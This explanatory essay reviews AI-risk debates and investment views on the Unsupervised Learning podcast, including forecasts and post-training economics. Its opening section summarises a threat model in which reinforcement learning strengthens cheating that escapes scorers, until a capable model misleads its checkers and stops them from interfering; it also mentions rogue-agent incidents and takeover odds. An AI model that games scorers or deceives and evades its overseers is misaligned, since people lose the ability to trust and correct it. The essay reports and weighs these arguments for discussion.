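Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, had discussed the larger danger with Dwarkesh Patel the month before, in an interview with a chapter called "From reward hacking to takeover". The worry starts with cheating, which reinforcement learning strengthens whenever the scorer misses it. Developers fix the cheating they notice, so the cheating that remains is hard to notice. In a weak model this means a few bad answers, but a much more capable model might learn that it scores best by misleading the people who check its work, and eventually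 by making sure they can't interfere.

The last step is the most doubtful. A model that cheats on a test may have learned only to cheat on tests, without forming any plan that extends beyond the current task. Greenblatt's side can reply that labs want agents that pursue goals for weeks, so they are training models to be persistent in a way that would make such a plan possible.

If cheating begins with scoring, better scoring is an obvious remedy, but it is hard to provide. Human scorers may spot tricks that a program would miss, but they are slow and expensive, and a capable model can learn what persuades them. AI scorers are fast enough, but they may share the blind spots of the model they are checking. Shlegeris and Effron spent the last ten minutes of the interview on whether AI models can be trusted to evaluate each other. They also spent nearly nine minutes on Shlegeris's proposals for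 better alignment and twelve on criticisms of the investigators' report, some of which he accepted.

Shlegeris also gave his odds of a full AI takeover, in a chapter of about two and a half minutes. Redpoint used the odds to advertise the episode, but the number isn't in the episode notes. Greenblatt put the chance of some form of takeover by 2040 at 35–40%, according to a summary of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). Amodei told Bartlett in 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation was perhaps 10 to 25%. His figure includes disasters that people cause with AI, whereas Greenblatt's is about AI systems taking control. None of these numbers is based on past cases, so they are best read as a sign of how worried each person is.

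### LeCun's case against language models, and against alarm

Shlegeris and Pachocki think the danger comes mainly from what training does to a model. LeCun told Effron that the design is at fault, and that language models are "intrinsically unsafe". According to Java Tech Enthusiast's summary of the interview, *LeCun Slams Hinton’s LLM Enthusiasm and Defends World‑Model Research*, his reason is that a language model has no built-in way to predict what an action will lead to and reject it if the result is dangerous. Developers can train it to behave well, but nothing guarantees that it will.

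His alternative, which he calls objective-driven AI, adds safety limits to JEPA's planning. The designers write one function, *C*(*s*), to measure how far a predicted result *s* falls short of the task, and another, *G*(*s*), to measure how dangerous it is. The system considers only plans for which *G*(*s*) stays below a limit, and picks the one with the lowest *C*(*s*). It checks this every time it acts, so a cleverly worded request can't get around the limit. The chapter on this approach in *EP20*, an interview he gave to another podcast, is titled "AI safety by construction, not fine-tuning".

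Suppose a household robot has to clear a table. *C* is the number of objects left on it, and *G* is the force with which the robot might hit a person. If nobody is nearby, sweeping every plate onto the floor gets a perfect score on both. The designers could add a penalty for broken plates, but they would still have to anticipate everything else that might go wrong. The safety function also can't respond to details that the world model has discarded as unpredictable. His design would make a rule much harder to evade, but people would still have to write the right rules, which is a large part of what worries the people he disagrees with.

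Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award with LeCun. Bengio also wants a new, safer kind of AI, but he thinks it is absurd for labs to race to have untrustworthy models design their successors. Hinton wants developers of the most powerful models to prove that they are safe before release, as drug companies must, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton has also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

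LeCun is much less worried. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed recent incidents with rogue agents on poor engineering around the models (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). The title of Constantin's article quotes LeCun's opinion of Amodei.

He can call language models unsafe and still dismiss the risk of extinction because he thinks they will never be capable enough to cause it. That depends on his claim that they can't really plan, which is already too strong. If he is right that nobody can reliably constrain these models but wrong about how capable they will become, his argument supports Hinton.

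### How soon it matters

LeCun also thinks that systems like JEPA could dominate AI research within five years. If he is right, machines that can plan in the physical world may arrive soon, and their designers will need good safety functions by then.

Kokotajlo's dates are earlier, though he moved them later during 2025. When *AI 2027* came out, he thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for the key breakthroughs, but his median was 2028 because he gave some probability to a much longer wait. That September, he argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours that AGI, by which he means AI that can do research and other intellectual work without people, could arrive by 2029. By November he was saying around 2030.

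Greenblatt's forecast is later still. He thinks AI could fully automate AI research by 2030 or 2031 and then fit four or five years of progress into one. He still puts high odds on a takeover, so a delay of a few years doesn't answer the argument behind *AI 2027*. The delay matters mainly for what people could do with the extra time. Hinton thinks governments may have only a year or two to prepare. That is shorter than any of these forecasts, but new regulators and safety tests have to be ready before the systems they are meant for.

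### Whether the labs can manage it themselves

Hassabis once thought that one careful lab could take responsibility for safety all the way to AGI. Sebastian Mallaby interviewed him for more than 30 hours for the biography *The Infinity Machine*. According to Mallaby, Hassabis now regards safety as a collective action problem that only governments can solve. Each lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but a lab that slows down alone falls behind the others without making anyone much safer.

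Hassabis learned this partly from experience. One chapter of Mallaby's interview covers a 2015 safety summit that backfired. OpenAI, which soon became DeepMind's main competitor, started at the end of that year. Hassabis later nearly took DeepMind out of Google, with a secret $1 billion pledge from the investor Reid Hoffman, but stayed. Mallaby and Effron spent only about two minutes on whether governments can fix the problem. Hassabis may well be right that no lab can fix it alone, but that doesn't mean governments can, since they compete too, as in *AI 2027*.

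Two years earlier, the show had treated this mostly as a question about regulation. Arthur Mensch runs Mistral, a French lab that publishes open-weight models and counts Redpoint as an investor. His March 2024 interview had chapters on the European Union's AI Act and on the policies he would change, and a 44-second segment on who should handle AI safety. During the negotiations over the law, Mensch had argued that it should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. That approach works best when the danger comes from a particular use, such as a bad medical product, but doesn't help much if a model can do serious damage before anyone has built a product with it.

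In June 2026, Effron, Ari Morcos and Rob Toews spent nearly four minutes of their roundup on the limits Anthropic had placed on its new model, Fable. According to the notes on Unsupervised Learning, even the company's biggest supporters were asking whether safety was a cover for "competitive positioning". LeCun had gone further the month before, attributing the safety concerns of companies such as Anthropic to commercial motives.

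Anthropic says the restrictions are meant to prevent misuse. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), which covers a later version, describes strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology in Fable. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which is the same underlying model. This fits Anthropic's explanation, since the restrictions cover two fields where misuse could be especially harmful, and legitimate users have a way around them. It doesn't rule out the other motive, because Anthropic still decides who qualifies. The sceptics would have much stronger evidence if Anthropic refused qualified applicants that compete with it. They also have their own interests, since Effron and Toews invest in start-ups, and many start-ups depend on access to the best models.

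Pachocki raised a problem that would remain even if a lab solved alignment. Near the end of the interview, Effron asked him what society was "under-thinking". Pachocki talked about jobs and wealth, and then about an automated company or laboratory that could achieve an enormous amount while controlled by a few people. He said it would need new forms of governance, and that he saw no obvious solution. OpenAI is trying to build such a laboratory, but Effron did not ask who would control it. Effron had recently become a father, and he asked instead how AI should change the way people raise children.

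Pachocki answered that people should keep their agency and set the direction. When Effron invited him to end the interview by promoting anything he liked, Pachocki returned to the topics of alignment and model monitoring, which he called "very urgent challenges" for policymakers as well as researchers.

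## Effron's views as an investor, and how the show's forecasts have fared

Effron invests in the kinds of companies his guests talk about. He works on Redpoint's early growth fund, which mostly invests at Series B, when a start-up has customers who like its product but its figures don't yet make success obvious. He often changes his opinions, so their dates matter. In The Full Ratchet's *How Model Progress Shifts the Goalposts*, he joked to the interviewer, the investor Nick Moran, that he might drop half of his views within three months. The interview is probably from autumn 2025, because he and Moran treat GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as new.

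We learn less about Effron from the older newsletter posts, since he wrote them with colleagues and they mostly report what builders had learned. They do show that Redpoint was already paying close attention to applications. In April 2024, he and three co-authors wrote in Unsupervised Learning of "an explosion of apps and products built on top of LLMs" (large language models).

### Whether models are interchangeable

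In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. That March, Effron told Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, that his biggest surprise of the past year was how quickly open models had caught up. He had thought of a lab's advantage as a period when only that lab could build products on its best model, and this period turned out to be much shorter than he expected.

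He and his colleagues discussed DeepSeek at Redpoint's annual meeting the same month. In the transcript, *Redpoint’s AI Investors Break Down What Separates Enduring AI Companies* (Effron, Chase and colleagues, 2025), Scott Raney reports that many of the firm's companies had switched from Anthropic to DeepSeek within weeks and cut their model costs by 80 to 90%. Patrick Chase said that "models are commoditizing", meaning that they are becoming so alike that buyers can choose on price. Effron didn't go that far. He thought a lab's value lay in the products it could build, because only three or four companies had a good enough model to make something like OpenAI's Deep Research.

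By the autumn he had a more detailed account of how open models affect prices. He told Moran that the hardest tasks always need the best model, while any model can do the easiest ones. As open models improve, more tasks move into the second group, and the labs have to charge less for them. He also thought progress had become harder to see. GPT-5 was clearly better at coding, but perhaps not noticeably better at answering ordinary ChatGPT questions. A legal AI company therefore learns more from testing a new model on its own legal tasks than from a standard benchmark.

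In April 2026, Effron revised a related assumption. He said in Latent Space's *AIE Europe Debrief + Agent Labs Thesis* (2026) that he had expected businesses that buy access to models to be among the labs' least loyal customers, but that programmers were sticking with Anthropic's Claude Code even though many people he spoke to thought OpenAI's Codex was as good or better. His co-host on that episode, swyx, who also works for the coding company Cognition, replied that these customers were buying a product and not just a model. He added that Claude Code was only a year old and that many people had already switched.

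These views are more compatible than they first appear. A company can switch models in a few days if the model is hidden inside its software, but people get used to a product they open every morning. If that's right, application companies should benefit from cheaper models but face a more serious threat from the labs' own products.

### What protects an application company

At the 2025 meeting, Effron said he asks three questions about an application company: whether it has an effective *wedge*, a first product that people badly want; whether it can build much more from there; and how much quality matters to its customers. The third matters because many customers will take a rival product that is 80% as good for half the price, and the whole market may end up competing on price.

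He therefore likes healthcare and law, where nobody wants to admit to a patient or client that they chose the second-best tool. He is more wary of work that companies already outsource, such as basic customer support. The existing budget makes it an easy place for an AI company to start, but these customers have already accepted lower quality for a lower price and will probably do so again.

In the autumn version of the list, the third item was defensibility in general. Effron doesn't expect a young company to have strong protection from competitors, only a plausible way of getting it, perhaps by connecting different groups in an industry or by building the broadest product. He said he had "gone back and forth" on whether exclusive data would provide it. Early in the boom, investors liked the idea that a company with unique data could train a model nobody else could match. He no longer believes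 this has happened, because adapting a model takes fairly little data. He now puts more weight on knowing which tests matter in a field and improving the product's results on them.

The argument about quality has a gap, because a law firm's insistence on quality doesn't help it choose among legal start-ups if they can all buy the same best model. Effron's colleague Alex Bard raised a version of this point at the meeting. In older business software, one company usually took most of a market, but he wasn't sure this would happen again when so much of the value comes from a model that all the competitors can use.

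Effron's answer in 2026 relied more on customers' patience. Methods for building AI products change every few months, so AI companies have to keep rebuilding theirs. He thinks an accounting firm or a bank will give its supplier a chance to rebuild, whereas software developers quickly leave for a better tool. This is one reason he finds developer-tool companies harder to back.

He also thinks people overrate the "death of software", the idea that everyone will soon generate their own programs and stop paying for them. He told Moran that someone has to maintain those programs, and that a company's employees need a common way of working that survives when people change jobs. He still expected new companies to displace some old ones.

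An example swyx gave the following spring supports Effron, at least for now. Swyx's events business was paying $200,000 a year for software that he thought he could replace for about $2,000. He hadn't switched because the rest of his team wasn't convinced, which is the sort of coordination problem Effron had in mind. But swyx expected to switch eventually, and thought the delay would be perhaps one year, not five. Effron could be right about why companies keep their software but still overestimate how long they will keep it.

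### How to judge very fast growth

Software investors used to look for companies whose annual recurring revenue tripled each year for two years and then doubled each year for three. A company that started at $2 million would reach $36 million after three years and $144 million after five. Moran asked Effron about a newer target, $100 million in less than three years.

Effron thought the old pattern still described a good business that investors would fund, but that it no longer showed a company had found one of the best markets in AI, because some AI companies were growing much faster. SaaStr's *The Redpoint Playbook* quotes him making the same point about *product-market fit*, the stage at which customers clearly want a product. He said the bar "has gone up in AI" because investors had now seen explosive growth.

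Fast growth can be misleading, though, because company boards have been pressing managers to try AI, and some early revenue comes from experiments that won't last. Suppose a company adds *N* dollars of new annual revenue every year and loses a fraction *c* of its existing revenue. Its revenue levels off at *N*/*c*, where gains equal losses. If it adds $50 million a year and loses 10%, it levels off at $500 million. If it loses half, the limit is $100 million. With annual contracts, the company loses nothing in its first year in either case, so the sales figures may look identical.

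Effron pointed out that if an investor waits two or three years to see which customers renew, everyone else can see it too and the price reflects it. He prefers to look for earlier signs, mainly by asking the doctors or lawyers who use a product whether they love it. He gives less weight to the enthusiasm of an "innovation person" at the customer's head office. Asking users is a sensible way to find out who will renew, but it can't show whether a lab will offer something better before the renewal date.

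### Should an application company train its own model?

Effron told Pachocki that nearly every company he spoke to was asking whether to do its own reinforcement learning. A company can train an open-weight model further on its own tasks, which is called *post-training*. It may want a smaller model that does the same work faster and more cheaply, or better answers than any general model gives.

Effron had long accepted the first reason and doubted the second. In March 2025 he cited BloombergGPT, a finance model that a new OpenAI model had soon outperformed. He thought a company that trained its own model to improve quality would usually get the same improvement from the labs within three to six months anyway.

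In April 2026 he said he was starting to change his mind. Application companies had been telling him that they rebuilt their features every three months anyway, so a trained model that lasted three months was no more wasteful than a feature that did. He now thinks training may be worthwhile if it costs about as much as assigning four engineers to a project for that long, but only if it is the best thing the company could do for its customers in those months. Often, connecting the model to more of the customer's data would help more. As swyx pointed out, the company can also reuse its training data when it moves to a newer model. A year earlier he had said something similar about Bloomberg, where the data pipeline and the team lasted longer than the model.

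Pachocki's answer was less favourable to training. In The Transcript Desk's transcript, he agreed that reinforcement learning can improve a model at a specific task with fairly little data, but said that putting examples and instructions in the prompt takes even less. He expected models to get much better at learning this way, and wasn't sure that "replicating a full RL pipeline" was right for most companies. Effron noted that they would still have to collect examples and define good work, but would put these in the prompt. OpenAI earns money when companies use its models this way, so it benefits from this advice. But it was also offering some customers a form of reinforcement learning on its models, which its product head, Olivier Godement, had discussed with Effron in December 2025.

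Yash Patil has the opposite interest, since Applied Compute sells post-training. Even so, his position in October 2026 was closer to Pachocki's than that interest would suggest. According to the episode notes in the German podcast directory radio.de, he advises companies to first improve the context and the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its work. He would change the model's parameters for a company's largest workloads, and for tasks that keep changing or depend on judgement. He also said that reinforcement learning generalises far less than pre-training, and that the hardest part is defining success.

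Whether training a custom model saves money depends heavily on the size of the workload. Suppose, as a rough example, that a company pays a lab 10 cents for every customer email its AI answers. The company then spends $500,000 training a smaller model that does the job equally well for 2 cents. It saves 8 cents an email, so it recovers the training cost after 6.25 million emails. If a new general model makes the trained one obsolete after three months, the company has to answer about 70,000 emails a day to break even. Only the biggest start-ups have that much work for a model.

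Danila Shtan, technology chief of the cloud company Nebius, told Effron in November that 95% of its customers run modified models. This gives Patil only limited support, because companies that rent computing power from Nebius are much more likely than others to want their own model, and a modification can be small.

Max Junestrand of Legora made the case for relying on the labs in March 2026, when Effron and Logan Bartlett interviewed him about a $550 million funding round. According to the episode notes on the podcast app Castbox, he said a model update can wipe out nine months of work. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in particular had forced Legora to rebuild core parts of its product. He considered this an advantage and thought competition among the labs helps his company. One plausible reason is that Legora can buy whichever model is best at the time, while the labs' rivalry keeps the price down.

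For most companies, then, Patil's order is sensible, and Pachocki would probably agree with its first step. The remaining disagreement is about the few companies with huge workloads, where the arithmetic supports Patil's view. The evidence that training gives customers better answers is weaker. In April, swyx said programmers often choose the models that Cursor and Cognition have trained for themselves, even without a subsidy, but he works for one of those companies. Effron said he couldn't tell how much of the benefit was real and how much was marketing.

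### Whether the labs will absorb the applications

All of this assumes that the labs leave room for application companies. Effron, Ari Morcos and Rob Toews discussed this in the June 2026 roundup, in what Unsupervised Learning calls the "Apps Are Cooked" debate. A lab can use its newest model before anyone else and sell its own product for less than it charges a competitor for the model. As the model gets better at long tasks, the competitor's software also has less to add.

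Coding is the example furthest along. In March 2025, Effron expected Anthropic to move further into coding products. He also expected Cursor, which sells a code editor and then relied on Anthropic's models, to look for alternatives. Both happened. By April 2026, swyx put Claude Code's annual revenue at $2.5 billion and cited a rumour of $2 billion for Cursor, which by then had trained its own model. Elon Musk's xAI then bought Cursor. The largest independent company in the field thus ended up inside a lab, though it wasn't simply crushed by one, since its investors presumably did well.

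The next fields the labs enter may be closer to Effron's own investments. Swyx thought the labs were most clearly going after finance and healthcare, though healthcare would be harder. He had also noticed that large companies want a dedicated partner besides the labs. Effron suggested they might want one because a lab earns more when a customer's AI processes more text, while a separate supplier can help the customer use less. That should matter more as companies stop experimenting and start paying attention to cost.

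In June, Morcos suggested a more drastic possibility, that a shortage of computing power could push the labs to suspend their APIs, the paid connections through which other companies' software uses their models. A lab with too few chips might prefer to keep them for its own products. Losing access would be far worse for a company like Legora than ordinary competition, and that risk gives application companies a reason to train their own models even if doing so doesn't save money. But they would need a good open-weight model to start from, and the three men also discussed whether Meta and the Chinese labs were becoming less willing to release them.

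### What Effron and Redpoint stand to gain

Effron led Redpoint's investments in Legora; Abridge, which makes AI software for doctors; and Physical Intelligence, which develops models for robots. Redpoint also lists Poolside, which trains coding models, and the finance company Ramp among his investments. The firm has also backed Mistral. Chase led its investments in Modal, which rents out computing power for AI, and Serval, which sells software for company IT departments.

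Many of these companies have supplied guests. Junestrand and Modal's Erik Bernhardsson have each appeared twice, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Jason Warner of Poolside and Jake Stauch of Serval have also appeared. A friendly interview with a well-known investor helps a company recruit staff and find customers, which helps Redpoint. The notes to Junestrand's March episode describe his funding round without mentioning Redpoint's stake in Legora. By September, the notes to each episode listed Legora among the companies Effron had backed.

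Effron may have invested in application companies because he already believed in them. A large investment is fairly good evidence that he means what he says, but it doesn't show that he is right. It also gives him a reason to be slow to notice if he's wrong, especially about healthcare and law.

Redpoint's interests also conflict with one another. Cheap, interchangeable models are good for Legora and Abridge but could be bad for Poolside. Effron is probably most credible when he says something inconvenient for his own investments. In 2025 he said he was surprised so many new companies were still training models, and that exclusive data hadn't protected application companies as investors had hoped. His optimism about robots should be treated with more caution. He told Moran that people underestimate progress in robotics, and added that he hoped this was true because Redpoint had invested in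 Physical Intelligence.

### How the forecasts have fared

The table covers the main forecasts from the December 2025 and June 2026 roundups, followed by three that Effron made on other podcasts. The show's notes don't attribute the June forecasts about robotics and life sciences to anyone.

| Who | When | Claim | Deadline | On 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Toews | December 2025, repeated June 2026 | Sam Altman will no longer be OpenAI's chief executive | End of 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
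| Ari Morcos | December 2025 | Better than even odds that a Chinese open model will be the world's best at some point | End of 2026 | No sign that it has happened |
| Ari Morcos | June 2026 | A compute shortage could push labs to suspend their APIs | None | Hasn't happened |
| Roundup | June 2026 | Robotics is nearing its "GPT-3 moment" | None | Too vague to score |
| Roundup | June 2026 | Anthropic's next chapter may be life sciences | None | Too vague to score |
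| Jacob Effron | March 2025 | Anthropic and Cursor will increasingly compete | Mainly the next 6 to 12 months | Right |
| Jacob Effron | About autumn 2025 | Agents will get much better at long tasks | One year | Right |
| Jacob Effron | April 2026 | Opinion of OpenAI and Anthropic will become more even | April 2027 | Open |

Toews argued in *10 AI Predictions For 2026* that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, would decide that someone else should prepare it to be a public company. He named Fidji Simo, then a senior executive there, as the most logical successor. By June, he and the others were discussing OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor. Altman was still running OpenAI when he appeared at Amazon's cloud conference at the start of December, as Moore (2026) reports in *The rate of change has really been astonishing*. OpenAI had delayed its stock market listing in October, according to Fortune's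 *Sam Altman*, an index of the magazine's articles, and this may have removed some of the pressure for a change.

Toews did better on the listing itself. He predicted that Anthropic would go public in 2026 and OpenAI would not. He appears to have been right about OpenAI, and Anthropic was still amending its securities filing in November. He also expected Altman and other leaders to talk less about superintelligence and more about selling AI to businesses. But at the Amazon conference, Altman told an audience of business customers that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Toews's firm says five of his ten predictions for 2025 came true, which gave little reason to treat any single prediction as likely.

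Whether Morcos's forecast about Chinese models was right depends on how one measures the best model. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. The gap could have been different earlier in the year, but in April Effron thought it was growing, and the June roundup was about open models falling behind.

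Morcos deserves a milder verdict than Toews because he gave odds. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Morcos meant 55%, his miss scores 0.55², or about 0.30. Someone who was certain of the same outcome would have scored 1, and someone who said 50% would have scored 0.25. Morcos therefore did only slightly worse than a coin toss on this question, though we can learn very little about how well he forecasts from one question.

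Morcos predicted that labs would cut off API access because they were short of chips. He gave no deadline, so the prediction can't clearly be proved wrong. Anthropic did announce on 30 November that it was pausing the general release of new frontier models, but the reason Dario Amodei gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) was that its filters against misuse needed to improve.

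Effron's two successful forecasts were safer than the others. Anthropic had already launched Claude Code when he predicted a contest with Cursor, and few people in the industry doubted that agents would improve. His April forecast is riskier, since he said he'd be "shocked" if opinion didn't swing at least partly back towards OpenAI within six to twelve months. But he didn't say how he would measure opinion, so the forecast may be hard to score.

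Redpoint hadn't released an end-of-year roundup by mid-November 2026. The previous one came out on 18 December, so Toews may still be asked about his Altman forecast before its deadline passes.
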